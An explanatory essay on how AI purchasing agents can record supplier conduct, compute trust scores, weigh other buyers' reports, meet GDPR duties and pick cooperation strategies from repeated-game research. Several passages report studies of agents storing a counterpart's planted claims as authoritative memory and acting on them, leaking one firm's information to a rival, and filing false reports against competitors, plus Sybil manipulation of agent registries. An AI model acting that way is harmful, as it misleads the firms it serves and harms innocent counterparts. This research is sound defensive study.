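The study can't show how useful a long memory is against a real cheat, because every player faced copies of itself and all of them would have done better by cooperating. The players were open models with at most 120 billion parameters, well behind the best systems of late 2026. Their histories listed only moves and payoffs, not explanations, evidence or repairs. The decline also isn't inevitable, since Liu and colleagues largely removed it in Mistral-7B by training the model on forward-looking reasoning.

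People show a milder version of the pattern. Ma and colleagues put 368 students into groups of eight and paired them randomly and anonymously within their group for at least 150 rounds. Depending on the group, students saw what they and their current partner had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings with each other. Over the last 70 rounds analysed, students who saw two past meetings cooperated most, about 60 per cent of the time, and those who saw none or four cooperated significantly less.

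A longer history had two opposing effects on cooperation. It gave past defections more weight, because seeing a defection on the screen lowered cooperation more than seeing past cooperation raised it. But students who saw a longer unbroken run of cooperation were less likely to break it. Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence against "an excessively long memory", but the longest memory it tested was four meetings, and the decline beyond that is only a prediction of the model that Ma and colleagues fitted to the data.

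Neither experiment tested entries like the one for March, but the experiments are still a good reason to separate what the firm stores from what the agent reads. Before the April order, the software could load the open claim, the last few deliveries, and a count of full and short deliveries, and leave the rest in the archive until it is needed for a dispute.

### How summaries and updates go wrong

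Having a model summarise the history keeps the reading short, but revising the summary after every order can make it less useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested repeated revision with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. By the tenth round of revision, it solved only 53 per cent of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

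Most of the damage came from rewriting lessons. In a larger test, accuracy was 43 per cent when the model revised its lessons in place, 50 per cent when it could only add new ones, and 77 per cent when it kept the original worked examples and wrote no lessons. Newer models also lost accuracy. GPT-5.5, managing its own memory, began at 78 per cent, peaked at 80 and ended at 68. Claude Sonnet 5 also fell from its peak, but it finished at 48 per cent, above the 40 per cent it had scored without memory.

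Zhang and colleagues found that models group together cases that don't belong together and drop the conditions under which a lesson holds. Both could happen to a conduct record. "One pallet missing in March, supplier blames depot" might become "had delivery problems in spring" and then "unreliable". The findings come from puzzles rather than trade, but they are a good reason to keep the original entries and to write each summary from them instead of from the previous summary.

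Even when every entry is intact, an agent has to find the right ones, combine them and ignore any that are out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that tests this. It simulates conversations between an assistant and ten users over a week, a month or a quarter, with almost 2,000 sessions per user in the longest version. The users change their minds, correct themselves and withdraw things they said earlier.

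Memora's score penalises answers that rely on outdated facts:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

Here P is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of required and outdated facts. Suppose an answer should include three current facts and leave out two outdated ones. If it includes all three but also repeats one outdated fact, then P is 1, F is 0.5, λ is 0.4, and the score is 0.8. A test that checked only for the required facts would give this answer full marks.

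Uddin and colleagues tested four language models that read as much of the history as would fit in their context windows, and six memory systems that stored and retrieved facts. The best memory system scored 72 out of 100 on recalling facts when the history covered a week, and 41 when it covered three months. On questions that required combining facts, such as how much of a budget was left, the best memory system score fell from 30 to 11. The memory systems also lost more points for outdated facts as the history grew. In all 25 wrong answers sampled from the questions that required combining facts, the system had failed to retrieve all the relevant facts.

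All six memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so current models probably do better. But "how many boxes does this supplier owe us?" is the same kind of question as the budget one, and a firm doesn't need a language model to answer it from memory. An ordinary database can add up the shortfalls and subtract the replacements, and the agent can read the total.

According to *PACMI* (2026), agents often fail to notice that a memory has become invalid, especially when new evidence only implies it. Memories that depend on the invalid one also need checking. If the missing pallet turns up in the buyer's own warehouse, the March entry changes, and so does the reason for any decision to stop prepaying. *PACMI* proposes storing links between memories and the evidence they rest on, so that software can trace what a correction affects. Its benchmark of 100 cases supplies the correct links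 in advance, so it does not test how well an agent would draw them itself.

### Text the counterpart plants

An agent can store a supplier's message without recording who sent it, and later treat it as the firm's own policy. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of error occurs. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim directly. In the other, the same claim came only from a source without the authority to settle the matter, such as a third-party report or a suggestion by the assistant. Seven models then turned the histories into stored memories, using seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory products.

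In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some of the unauthorised claims ended up looking more authoritative than their source allowed. The remaining combination had stored none of them. The models dropped most of the unauthorised claims, but about two thirds of those they kept gained authority in this way. When Zhan and colleagues gave models a memory stripped of its source and then a related task, the models took an unauthorised action in about half the cases.

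The remedy was a program that traced each memory to the message supporting it and labelled the memory according to who had sent that message. In a test of the whole process, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero, and success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40 per cent. In the March entry, the supplier's excuse should carry such a label wherever it is copied, including into summaries. The label only identifies who gave the excuse, so the agent has to check whether it is true by comparing it with the delivery note and the count.

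### Information that belongs to another principal

Suppose a software company runs purchasing agents for two competing firms and keeps one shared memory for both. While working for the first firm, an agent learns that a supplier will sell at 8 per cent below list price. A week later, an agent uses this to bargain with the same supplier for the second firm. The information is true and useful, but the first firm never agreed to share it.

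*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends contextual integrity as the test of whether a memory should pass from one agent to another, meaning that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. The paper cites evidence that capable models disclose things that people in the same position would keep to themselves, and that outsiders can extract private records from an agent's memory with carefully worded questions. A supplier could use such questions to find out what the buyer has written about it or its rivals.

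*GateMem* (2026) tested agents that share one memory among many people in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households. Its 2,218 test questions check whether an agent gives information to people entitled to it, withholds it from others, and stops revealing what someone has asked it to delete. No method did well on all three. Putting the entire history into the prompt often gave the best overall result but required a lot of computing. Systems that retrieved only selected memories needed less computing in some settings, but still leaked restricted or deleted information.

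An instruction to be discreet is therefore weak protection. The software company should give each firm a separate store that the other firm's agent cannot open. If it wants to pool reports of short deliveries, it needs both firms' agreement. Each firm's agent should then treat the other firm's reports as reputation, separate from its own experience.

### How long an entry should count

An entry has to affect enough later orders to deter cheating. Suppose both sides defect for as long as the entry counts. With the box-order payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9, a supplier whose entry lapses after one order loses an expected 1.8 points, less than the 2 it gained by shipping short. If the entry lasts for two orders, the expected loss is about 3.4. Two orders is a minimum, since the entry may have to last longer to deter a supplier that hopes nobody will count the boxes.

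It makes sense to set the period in orders as well as months, because six months cover six deliveries from the box supplier but perhaps none from a firm that services the boiler once a year. Records of good conduct should expire too, or a supplier under new owners could benefit for years from deliveries made under the old ones. An entry can count for less over time before it expires.

The firm may need the evidence for longer than the agent needs the entry. In England and Wales, a firm generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so it has a reason to keep the delivery note even after the agent has stopped reading the March entry. At the review date, someone should check whether the claim has closed and whether the explanation proved true, then renew, archive or delete the entry. If nobody does the review, the safer default is for the agent to stop using an entry whose claim has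 closed and keep one whose claim is still open.

### What the law requires when the counterpart is a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in amended form, protects information about identifiable living people. It covers a customer's refund history and any entry that names the dispatcher or concerns a self-employed trader, but not most of what the purchasing agent stores about a supplier company. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that opinions about a person also count as personal data, so the GDPR covers both the label "dishonest customer" and the list of claims behind it.

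The GDPR sets no fixed number of years for storage. An organisation may keep identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires, and it must be able to justify the period it chooses. Preventing fraud can be a legitimate purpose for a shop's refund records, but it would hardly justify keeping a record of one honest refund for a decade, or using the records to decide which customers get a discount.

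A customer can ask the shop for a copy of the data and ask what the shop uses it for, who has received it, how long the shop plans to keep it and, if it came from someone else, where it came from. The shop normally has one month to reply. An entry with dates, evidence and a review date already contains much of the answer. If the shop stored only "dishonest customer", it would have to disclose that phrase and justify it without any recorded evidence.

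The customer can have wrong data corrected and can add a statement if the data is incomplete. The explanation field is the natural place for that statement. While the shop checks a disputed entry, the customer can generally require the shop to stop using it, so the agent's software needs a way to suspend an entry without deleting it.

The right to erasure applies only in certain cases, such as when the shop no longer needs the data, held it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep it after the customer objects. The shop can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep it, so a customer can't have the record of an open refund dispute deleted.

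When the right does apply, the shop must delete more than the original entry, because the fact may survive in a summary, a search index or another agent's notes. The shop also generally has to tell anyone it passed the data to. *GateMem* checks only whether an agent still reveals deleted information, so a perfect score would not prove that the data had gone. If each summary linked back to its entries, the shop would at least know where to look.

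## Turning the record into a judgement of trust

The purchasing agent's entry for March lists what the supplier promised and what arrived. The agent also needs a forecast for April, which is harder because trade is full of noise, meaning errors in acting or observing that can make an honest counterpart look like a defector, or the reverse. The record shows the same figure of 900 whether the cause was fraud, a forgotten pallet or a miscount in the buyer's own warehouse.

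### Error or intent

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much one failure should count. Suppose that 90 per cent of suppliers are honest and still deliver short 10 per cent of the time, through ordinary mistakes. The remaining 10 per cent deliver short 70 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 new suppliers, 900 are honest, and 90 of those fail on the first order. Of the other 100, 70 fail. So 90 of the 160 suppliers that failed are honest:

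P(honest | one failure) = (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.09/0.16 ≈ 56%

On the second order, 9 of those 90 honest suppliers fail again, and so do 49 of the 70 others:

P(honest | two failures) = (0.9 × 0.1²)/(0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.7²) = 0.009/0.058 ≈ 16%

After one short delivery, then, the supplier is still more likely to be honest than not. Each short delivery divides the odds of honesty by 7 (0.7/0.1), and each full delivery multiplies them by 3 (0.9/0.3), so two full deliveries more than make up for one short one.

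These figures depend heavily on how often honest suppliers fail. If they fail only 2 per cent of the time, a single short delivery cuts the chance that a supplier is honest to about 20 per cent. The firm therefore needs a realistic error rate for the trade that includes the firm's own miscounts. The calculation for two failures also assumes that they are independent. If one faulty stock system caused both, the second adds little evidence.

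How a supplier handles a failure can be more informative than the failure itself. Suppose honest suppliers report half of their shortfalls before the buyer notices, and other suppliers report 5 per cent of theirs. After a single shortfall, a supplier that reports it first is about 93 per cent likely to be honest, while one that stays silent is about 40 per cent likely to be.

Even a supplier in the worse group may be careless rather than dishonest. The difference hardly affects next month's payment terms, because boxes are just as likely to be missing either way, but it is very important to consider before anyone accuses the supplier of cheating.

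### A running score

The two-group calculation needs figures that a small firm may not have. A simpler method uses only the supplier's own history to produce a trust score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a counterpart is to honour the next deal. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed this formula for online trade:

trust = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2)

The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is, given the counts so far. The score is the average of that curve. Adding 1 to the good deals and 2 to the total is equivalent to starting every counterpart with one good and one bad deal, so a newcomer scores 0.5. Eight good deliveries and two bad ones give 9/12, or 0.75.

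The plain formula ignores the order of events. As ElSalamouny (2009) points out, it assumes that a party's chance of success never changes. Jøsang and Ismail address this by multiplying all the old evidence by a forgetting factor before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, the latest delivery counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. Ten deliveries then add up to 6.51 units of evidence instead of 10.

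| Ten deliveries, two of them bad | Good evidence | Bad evidence | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting, any order | 8 | 2 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Factor of 0.9, bad ones first | 5.70 | 0.82 | 6.70/8.51 = 0.79 |
| Factor of 0.9, bad ones last | 4.61 | 1.90 | 5.61/8.51 = 0.66 |

Forgetting also limits how much a good history can protect a supplier. With a factor of 0.9, the evidence never adds up to more than 10 units, so no score can pass 11/12, or about 0.92. A supplier with 36 full deliveries is already close to that limit, and one short delivery lowers its score to 0.83. Without forgetting, the same delivery would lower it only from 0.97 to 0.95.

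The starting value also needs thought. In the two-group example, a new supplier has an 84 per cent chance of delivering in full, so 0.5 is too low, and a firm that knows its market could start from better counts. But any supplier whose score falls below the starting value gains by returning under a new name. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes *Sporas*, an older reputation system that removes this incentive by starting newcomers at the minimum, which is another way of making them earn trust.

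Someone also has to decide what counts as a good outcome. Jøsang and Ismail allow partial credit, so a delivery of 900 boxes out of 1,000 could count as 0.9 good and 0.1 bad. A supplier that shipped 900 every month would then score near 0.9 without ever filling an order completely. If the score is meant to predict whether the supplier will deliver what it promised, 900 boxes should count as a bad delivery, and the size of the shortfall should go in a separate field.

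### When agents know whom to distrust and do not use it

A trust score is useful only if it changes what the agent does. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, using a set-up called TASMAN. Five language-model agents, playing parties such as a delivery company, a city transport department and a couriers' guild, negotiated 20 projects in succession. Each project had five issues with four options each. A deal needed four of the five votes, and the parties had up to 15 rounds to reach one.

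Each party had private scores for the options and a minimum it would accept. One party was a saboteur with a plausible cover story, who secretly did best if every negotiation failed. In every game, some deals met the minimums of all four honest parties, who could pass them without the saboteur's vote. Agents kept only the trust scores from earlier games, not the transcripts.

After each game, the agents scored one another by one of three methods:

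- With the beta system, the model counted good and bad acts in the transcript and ordinary code computed the score, with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Breaking a commitment counted as bad, as did raising a new objection without explanation once the old one had been met. Firmness and rejections alone did not.
- With a rubric, the model worked out five measures, such as how often a party's rejection had sunk a deal and whether its votes contradicted its stated priorities, and chose how to weight them.
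- With free-form judgement, the model picked its own criteria. It relied mostly on consistency and willingness to compromise.

Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Two other models already agreed in over 94 per cent of games, which left little room for improvement. Versions that did not reason before answering often accepted deals below their own minimum.

In the setting with two hard bargainers and two easy-going parties, between 82.5 and 100 per cent of assessments gave the saboteur the lowest score by the fifth game. Over all 20 games, free-form judgement was the best of the three methods for Gemini (about 98 per cent) and the worst for Grok (75 to 89 per cent), while the rubric was best for Grok and worst for Gemini. The beta system came second for both models and never fell below 89 per cent. It separated the parties mainly by raising the honest parties'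 scores to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed near 0.5, close to a newcomer's, because it obstructed carefully and committed few clearly bad acts that the system could count.

The next table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal, excluding the rubric. "Guidance" means that the prompt included advice on using the scores, for example that a tolerable deal from trusted parties was probably close to the best available, and that a proposer should treat a distrusted party's vote as lost and satisfy everyone else.

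| Condition | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Beta scores, no guidance | 53.0 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Free-form scores, no guidance | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Beta scores and guidance | 50.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
| Free-form scores and guidance | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| Guidance, every score fixed at 0.5 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
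| Guidance, random scores | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

Each figure comes from 200 games, and many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Scores without guidance never produced a statistically clear gain. With guidance, Grok gained up to 23 points. The two controls at the bottom show that the guidance didn't achieve this by itself, since no result with uninformative scores was clearly better than having no scores at all.

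Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust-agreement gap" for the loss that results when good scores go unused. To measure part of it, they gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided ones had formed. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points. Because the scores were the same, the improvement came from how the guided agents used them. With two hard bargainers, the rise was too small to be clear.

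The agents' private reasoning suggests why they failed. Typically, an honest party proposed a deal that suited all the honest parties, but the saboteur rejected it and so did one hard bargainer, who hoped for something better. Most of these hard bargainers had already ranked the saboteur last. But in their reasoning they almost never mentioned that their own vote was decisive because the saboteur was certain to reject the deal. Gemini explicitly ignored or overrode its trust scores in at least 74 per cent of these cases, which fits its weaker response to guidance. Grok did so in at most 16 per cent.

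An agent's role could also distort its judgement. Under free-form scoring with guidance, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from its easy-going agents. Hard bargainers often read constant rejection as a sign of reliability. The beta system and the rubric mostly removed this difference. That is a good reason to have a model supply the evidence and code do the arithmetic.

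TASMAN had only one saboteur, and neither of its main models is among the most capable in late 2026. A purchasing agent also has less reason to seek agreement for its own sake, since its job includes turning down bad prices. Still, the firm shouldn't assume that an agent will use a score like "trust: 0.75" properly.

Simple arithmetic can guide the decision to prepay. Prepaying saves the firm £80 a month, and a short delivery of 100 boxes costs it £400 if it never gets the money back. Prepaying is worthwhile when £80 is more than (1 − trust) × £400, which means a trust score above 0.8. If the firm expects to recover half of what it loses, the score only needs to be above 0.6. If a dishonest supplier might keep the whole £4,000, the score would have to be above 0.98, which a beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 cannot reach. The same score can therefore justify prepaying in one case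 and not in another, and whether to stop ordering altogether is a separate question.

### What other buyers' reports add

A firm that has never bought from a supplier has no record to score. It can ask others about the supplier, and their reports make up the supplier's reputation.

Reports can also deter cheating that no single buyer could deter. Take the payoffs from the box orders and suppose there is only a 0.4 chance of another order. A supplier that ships short gains 2 points now and loses an expected 1.33 later if the buyer stops cooperating for good, so it gains more by cheating. If one other buyer with the same payoffs and the same chance of another order hears about it and also stops cooperating, the expected loss doubles to 2.67, which is more than the supplier gains. If the other buyer believes a false report, an honest supplier loses the same expected 1.33 from that buyer.

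*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how reports affect language models that never meet the same partner twice. In each round, one agent could give up an amount c to give another a larger benefit b, and each then took the opposite role with a new partner. Helping can bring an agent b in the next round only if its next partner knows that it helped. In that case, helping is worthwhile if b, discounted for the wait, is at least c.

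A report that gives reasons is more useful than a rating. Without reports, the four reasoning models never helped, and the four ordinary chat models helped 0 to 36 per cent of the time. When recipients could post a public message about how the giver had behaved, cooperation across the eight models rose to between 60 and 100 per cent. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, and several models still cooperated less than they had with messages when the meaning was agreed.

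People respond to reports too. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2007 experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues in which participants acted on gossip despite its errors. It also cites Fehr and Sutter (2019), who found that people became more trustworthy when an observer could send a message about them, though much of the effect came from the observer's presence alone.

The agent should store reports from others separately from its own experience. *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* (2011) describes *Repage*, a model of social judgement that keeps an agent's own evaluation apart from what it has heard and lets the agent decide whether to combine them. Agents in that model can repeat a rumour without believing it, so a supplier can get a bad reputation even if most of the agents spreading the rumour don't believe it.

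When the agent does combine the two, a report should count for less than something it saw itself. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report by the reporter's own standing. Suppose a reporter has made a accurate reports and f false ones in the past, and now describes n deliveries by a supplier, x of them bad. The agent adds this much to its bad evidence:

2ax/((f + 2)(n + 2) + 2a)

If a reporter has been right three times and never wrong, the four failures it reports count as about 1.3. If it has also been wrong three times, they count as about 0.7. A stranger's report counts as nothing. If the agent has itself seen eight good and two bad deliveries, adding the 1.3 failures lowers the supplier's score from 0.75 to about 0.68, whereas four failures at full weight would lower it to 0.56. The agent should judge a reporter by the accuracy of its past reports, because a firm that always pays on time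 may still lie about a rival's favourite supplier.

Jøsang and Ismail also warn against counting the same feedback twice. If three firms repeat one buyer's complaint about a short delivery, the agent should count it once, which it can do only if each report names its original source.

### How lies and fake crowds corrupt reports

The simplest fraud is for friends to give one another good ratings. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other and making some honest sales. Giving more weight to feedback on large deals would have helped.

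A Sybil attack does the same on a larger scale, with one party controlling many identities. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues studied ERC-8004, a set of public blockchain registries where AI agents can register and receive feedback. By 13 May 2026, the registries had received more than 170,000 registrations and 150,000 pieces of feedback on three blockchains. About 99 per cent of the feedback came with no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent.

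Xiong and colleagues flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, because the same source had first funded their accounts. Shared funding doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts, but many of the linked reviewers also reused the same scores and labels. On two of the three blockchains, removing the flagged feedback left more than three quarters of the rated agents with no feedback.

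A manipulator could push a typical agent's average past 90 out of 100 with one extra review, for less than six cents. The registry also accepted numbers far outside the normal range. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero.

Competitors have a reason to lie in the other direction. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents report rule-breaking in simulated markets, where any report removed the accused. Half of the agents ran on a model trained on bad advice and insecure code, none of which mentioned reporting. In two of the three simulations, these agents filed many false reports against competitors, and well-behaved agents were removed almost as fast as the others. In the third, a shared fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, because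 overfishing by others hurt them too. A reporter's interests are therefore a useful clue to how much to trust its reports.

One defence is to discard ratings that disagree with the majority, but *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) explains that this makes matters worse when most ratings are fake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to the principal behind it, so that a thousand endorsements from one company count no more than one.

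Another defence is to make ratings expensive to manipulate. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by tracing real payments outwards from those a buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating these ratings cost 20 per cent of the buyers' total spending. The method needs a public record of payments, which doesn't exist for a box supplier paid by bank transfer.

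### How Cairn weighs reports

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working service that pools agents' ratings of tools, data sources and other agents. Cairn extends the beta system by giving each rating a score s, from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and a weight w, normally 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection without use. It adds w × s to the good evidence and w × (1 − s) to the bad, and all evidence loses half its value every three days.

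It then pulls the result towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. With n units of evidence left after decay, confidence is c = n/(n + 3), and the published score is

c × trust + (1 − c) × 0.5

Suppose an unrated agent receives one rating of zero at full weight. The beta score falls to 1/3, confidence is 1/4, and the published score is 0.458, so a single dishonest rater can do little damage. But ten such ratings in quick succession would lower the published score to about 0.18, and the formula does not account for whether the raters have been truthful before.

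In Chard and colleagues' simulations, Cairn rated almost no honest agents as untrustworthy while slanderers were a minority of the raters, but nearly all of them as the slanderers' share approached half. It worked better on agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad, detecting 95 per cent of them within the simulated period.

A strict cut-off made liars much harder to detect. Agents that refused to use anyone with a score below 0.5, or with too little evidence behind the score, stopped producing the ratings that would have exposed the liars. The F1 score for detection, which accounts for both missed liars and false alarms, fell from almost perfect to 0.07 out of 1. A buyer that wants to know whether a supplier has improved has to place a small order occasionally, or hear from someone who has.

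Warnings were also hard to find. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn by task, the right entry appeared in the top five results only 34 per cent of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, and 72 per cent of the time otherwise. An agent that finds no complaints about a supplier therefore has only weak evidence that there aren't any.

The three-day half-life suits online tools, which many agents use every day and which can break overnight. It would be far too short for a supplier that delivers once a month, because last month's delivery would keep only a thousandth of its weight by the next order.

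### Passing on a bad experience

The purchasing agent may know something that would help other buyers. Sharing it is first of all the firm's decision, because the delivery history belongs to the firm and may reveal its prices and volumes. The firm could let the agent report to a marketplace that asks for ratings after every order, or answer a buyer who is considering the same supplier, but forbid unprompted broadcasts.

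Within those limits, the agent should pass on what it observed first-hand and can support with evidence. A report might read: "We paid for 1,000 boxes and counted 900 on 10 March. The supplier says one pallet stayed at its depot. The claim is open." The report should not call the supplier dishonest. In the Bayesian example, 56 per cent of suppliers with one failure are honest, so an agent that called them all dishonest would be wrong more often than right. The agent should report good deliveries as readily as bad ones, and let others report their own complaints.

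Reporting a supplier to others needs more care than changing the firm's own terms. If a miscount leads the agent to pay only after counting the goods, the supplier waits a few days for its money, but if ten other buyers act on the same miscount, the supplier may lose much of its trade. Unless there is an urgent danger, such as an active payment fraud, the agent should put the facts to the supplier and give it time to answer before telling anyone else. Someone at the firm should approve any allegation of dishonesty. Zhu and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could spread defamation and exclude people unfairly. An agreement among competing buyers to boycott a supplier may also break competition law.

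The accused seller should be able to see the report and reply where other buyers will read it. Despite its faults, ERC-8004 lets anyone attach a response to a piece of feedback, and lets reviewers withdraw feedback while leaving a visible trace. If the missing pallet turns up in the buyer's warehouse, the buyer's agent should send a correction to everyone who received the complaint.

False accusations should also count against the accuser. Ye and Steinhardt's best rules tracked each reporter's reliability over time, treating occasional mistakes leniently and penalising repeated false reports more and more heavily. Compared with removing anyone who was reported, one such rule halved the share of well-behaved agents removed while still catching as many bad ones. In their simulations, a judge model could check each accusation against the transcript. A marketplace would have no transcript of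 what happened on a loading dock, so it would need delivery notes, photographs or a second count to tell a false report from an honest dispute.

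## When to cooperate, retaliate and forgive

A trust score estimates how likely the supplier is to deliver in full in April, but that likelihood also depends on how the purchasing agent responds to the March shortfall. If the supplier loses nothing by shipping 900 boxes, it has a reason to do it again. But ending all future trade over a forgotten pallet would leave the supplier no reason to put things right. So the agent needs a rule for responding, preferably one the supplier can work out from the agent's behaviour.

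### Six simple rules

Game theorists have studied several rules for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the box-order version, the buyer cooperates by letting the payment stand and defects by reversing it. Every rule in the table starts with cooperation.

| Rule | What the buyer does on later orders |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Lets every payment stand |
| Permanent punishment ("grim trigger") | Cooperates until either side defects, then defects on every order |
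| Tit-for-tat | Copies the supplier's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Copies the supplier's last move, but forgives each defection with a fixed probability g |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Retaliates like tit-for-tat, but accepts retaliation for its own defection without answering it |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats its own last move if that earned 3 or 5, and switches if it earned 0 or 1 |

James Friedman used permanent punishment in *A Noncooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) to show how repetition can make cooperation stable. Tit-for-tat is older, and according to *Game theory in biology*, Rapoport and Chammah briefly mentioned it in a 1965 book on experiments with students. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied generous tit-for-tat in *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992) and win-stay, lose-shift in a 1993 paper. Robert Sugden described contrite tit-for-tat in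 1986, and Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes Allow Evolutionary Stability in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1989) that it can be stable when players sometimes err.

### What Axelrod's tournaments showed

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the first, 14 researchers submitted programs, and each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the same as in the box-order example. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, came first with an average of 504 points a game, where constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600. The second tournament had 63 programs, whose entrants had seen an analysis of the first and did not know how long each game would last. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: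 it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily understand it.

Tit-for-tat's second win was partly luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980s code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times, as described in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Borufsen's program behaved much like tit-for-tat, but it could break out of a cycle of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checked whether its opponent seemed random or hostile.

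Tit-for-tat also had cooperative opponents. The average program in the reruns cooperated 75 per cent of the time, probably because many entrants had designed theirs to work well with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1 per cent chance of switching between cooperation and defection, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. In a tournament of 272 strategies without these random errors, the best of Axelrod's original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth, behind several strategies that computers had evolved or trained. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, that tit-for-tat never won.

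Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol Rapoport, who entered tit-for-tat), Seale and Colman object to the tournament format in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer* (2015). They took the scores from the first tournament, split the programs into three groups of five, and sent each group's winner to a final. Over all 756,756 possible splits, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the finals, and a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30 per cent. They also point out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a single game.

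A firm needn't worry about that last point, since it wants profit and doesn't have to earn more than its supplier. The change of format is a better objection, because it shows how much the ranking depended on a few weak programs that happened to enter. But in the new format too, eight programs that were never the first to defect took 99.7 per cent of the wins. "Don't cheat first" is therefore a much safer lesson from Axelrod's first tournament than "copy the last move".

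### One mistake, order by order

Suppose that buyer and supplier both play tit-for-tat, and on the second order the supplier's warehouse leaves a pallet behind by accident.

| Order | Buyer | Supplier | Payoffs (buyer, supplier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays | Delivers in full | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Pays | Delivers short by mistake | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Reverses the payment | Delivers in full | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Pays | Delivers short | 0, 5 |
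| 5 | Reverses the payment | Delivers in full | 5, 0 |

On the third order, the buyer retaliates for the short delivery, while the supplier delivers in full because the buyer had paid earlier. On the fourth, they swap roles. Each side now averages 2.5 instead of 3, and the pattern continues because each only copies the other.

Only another mistake can end the alternation. If the side that was about to retaliate cooperates by accident, trade returns to normal. If the side that was about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect, and then both keep defecting until yet another mistake restarts the alternation. During alternation, these two outcomes are equally likely. During normal trade or mutual defection, a mistake by either side starts the alternation. Over a very long relationship, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in normal trade, half in alternation and a quarter in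 mutual defection:

(1/4 × 3) + (1/2 × 2.5) + (1/4 × 1) = 2.25

The result is the same whether mistakes happen once in 100 orders or once in 10,000, because rarer mistakes take longer both to start a dispute and to end one.

Few trading relationships last long enough to reach that average. The next table gives the expected totals from the order with the mistake onwards, if both sides follow the same rule and nobody errs again. It uses a continuation probability of 0.9, at which unbroken honest trade is worth 30 points to each side.

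| Rule | What follows the mistake | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Normal trade at once | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Permanent punishment | Mutual defection for good | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating retaliation | 23.7 | 26.3 |
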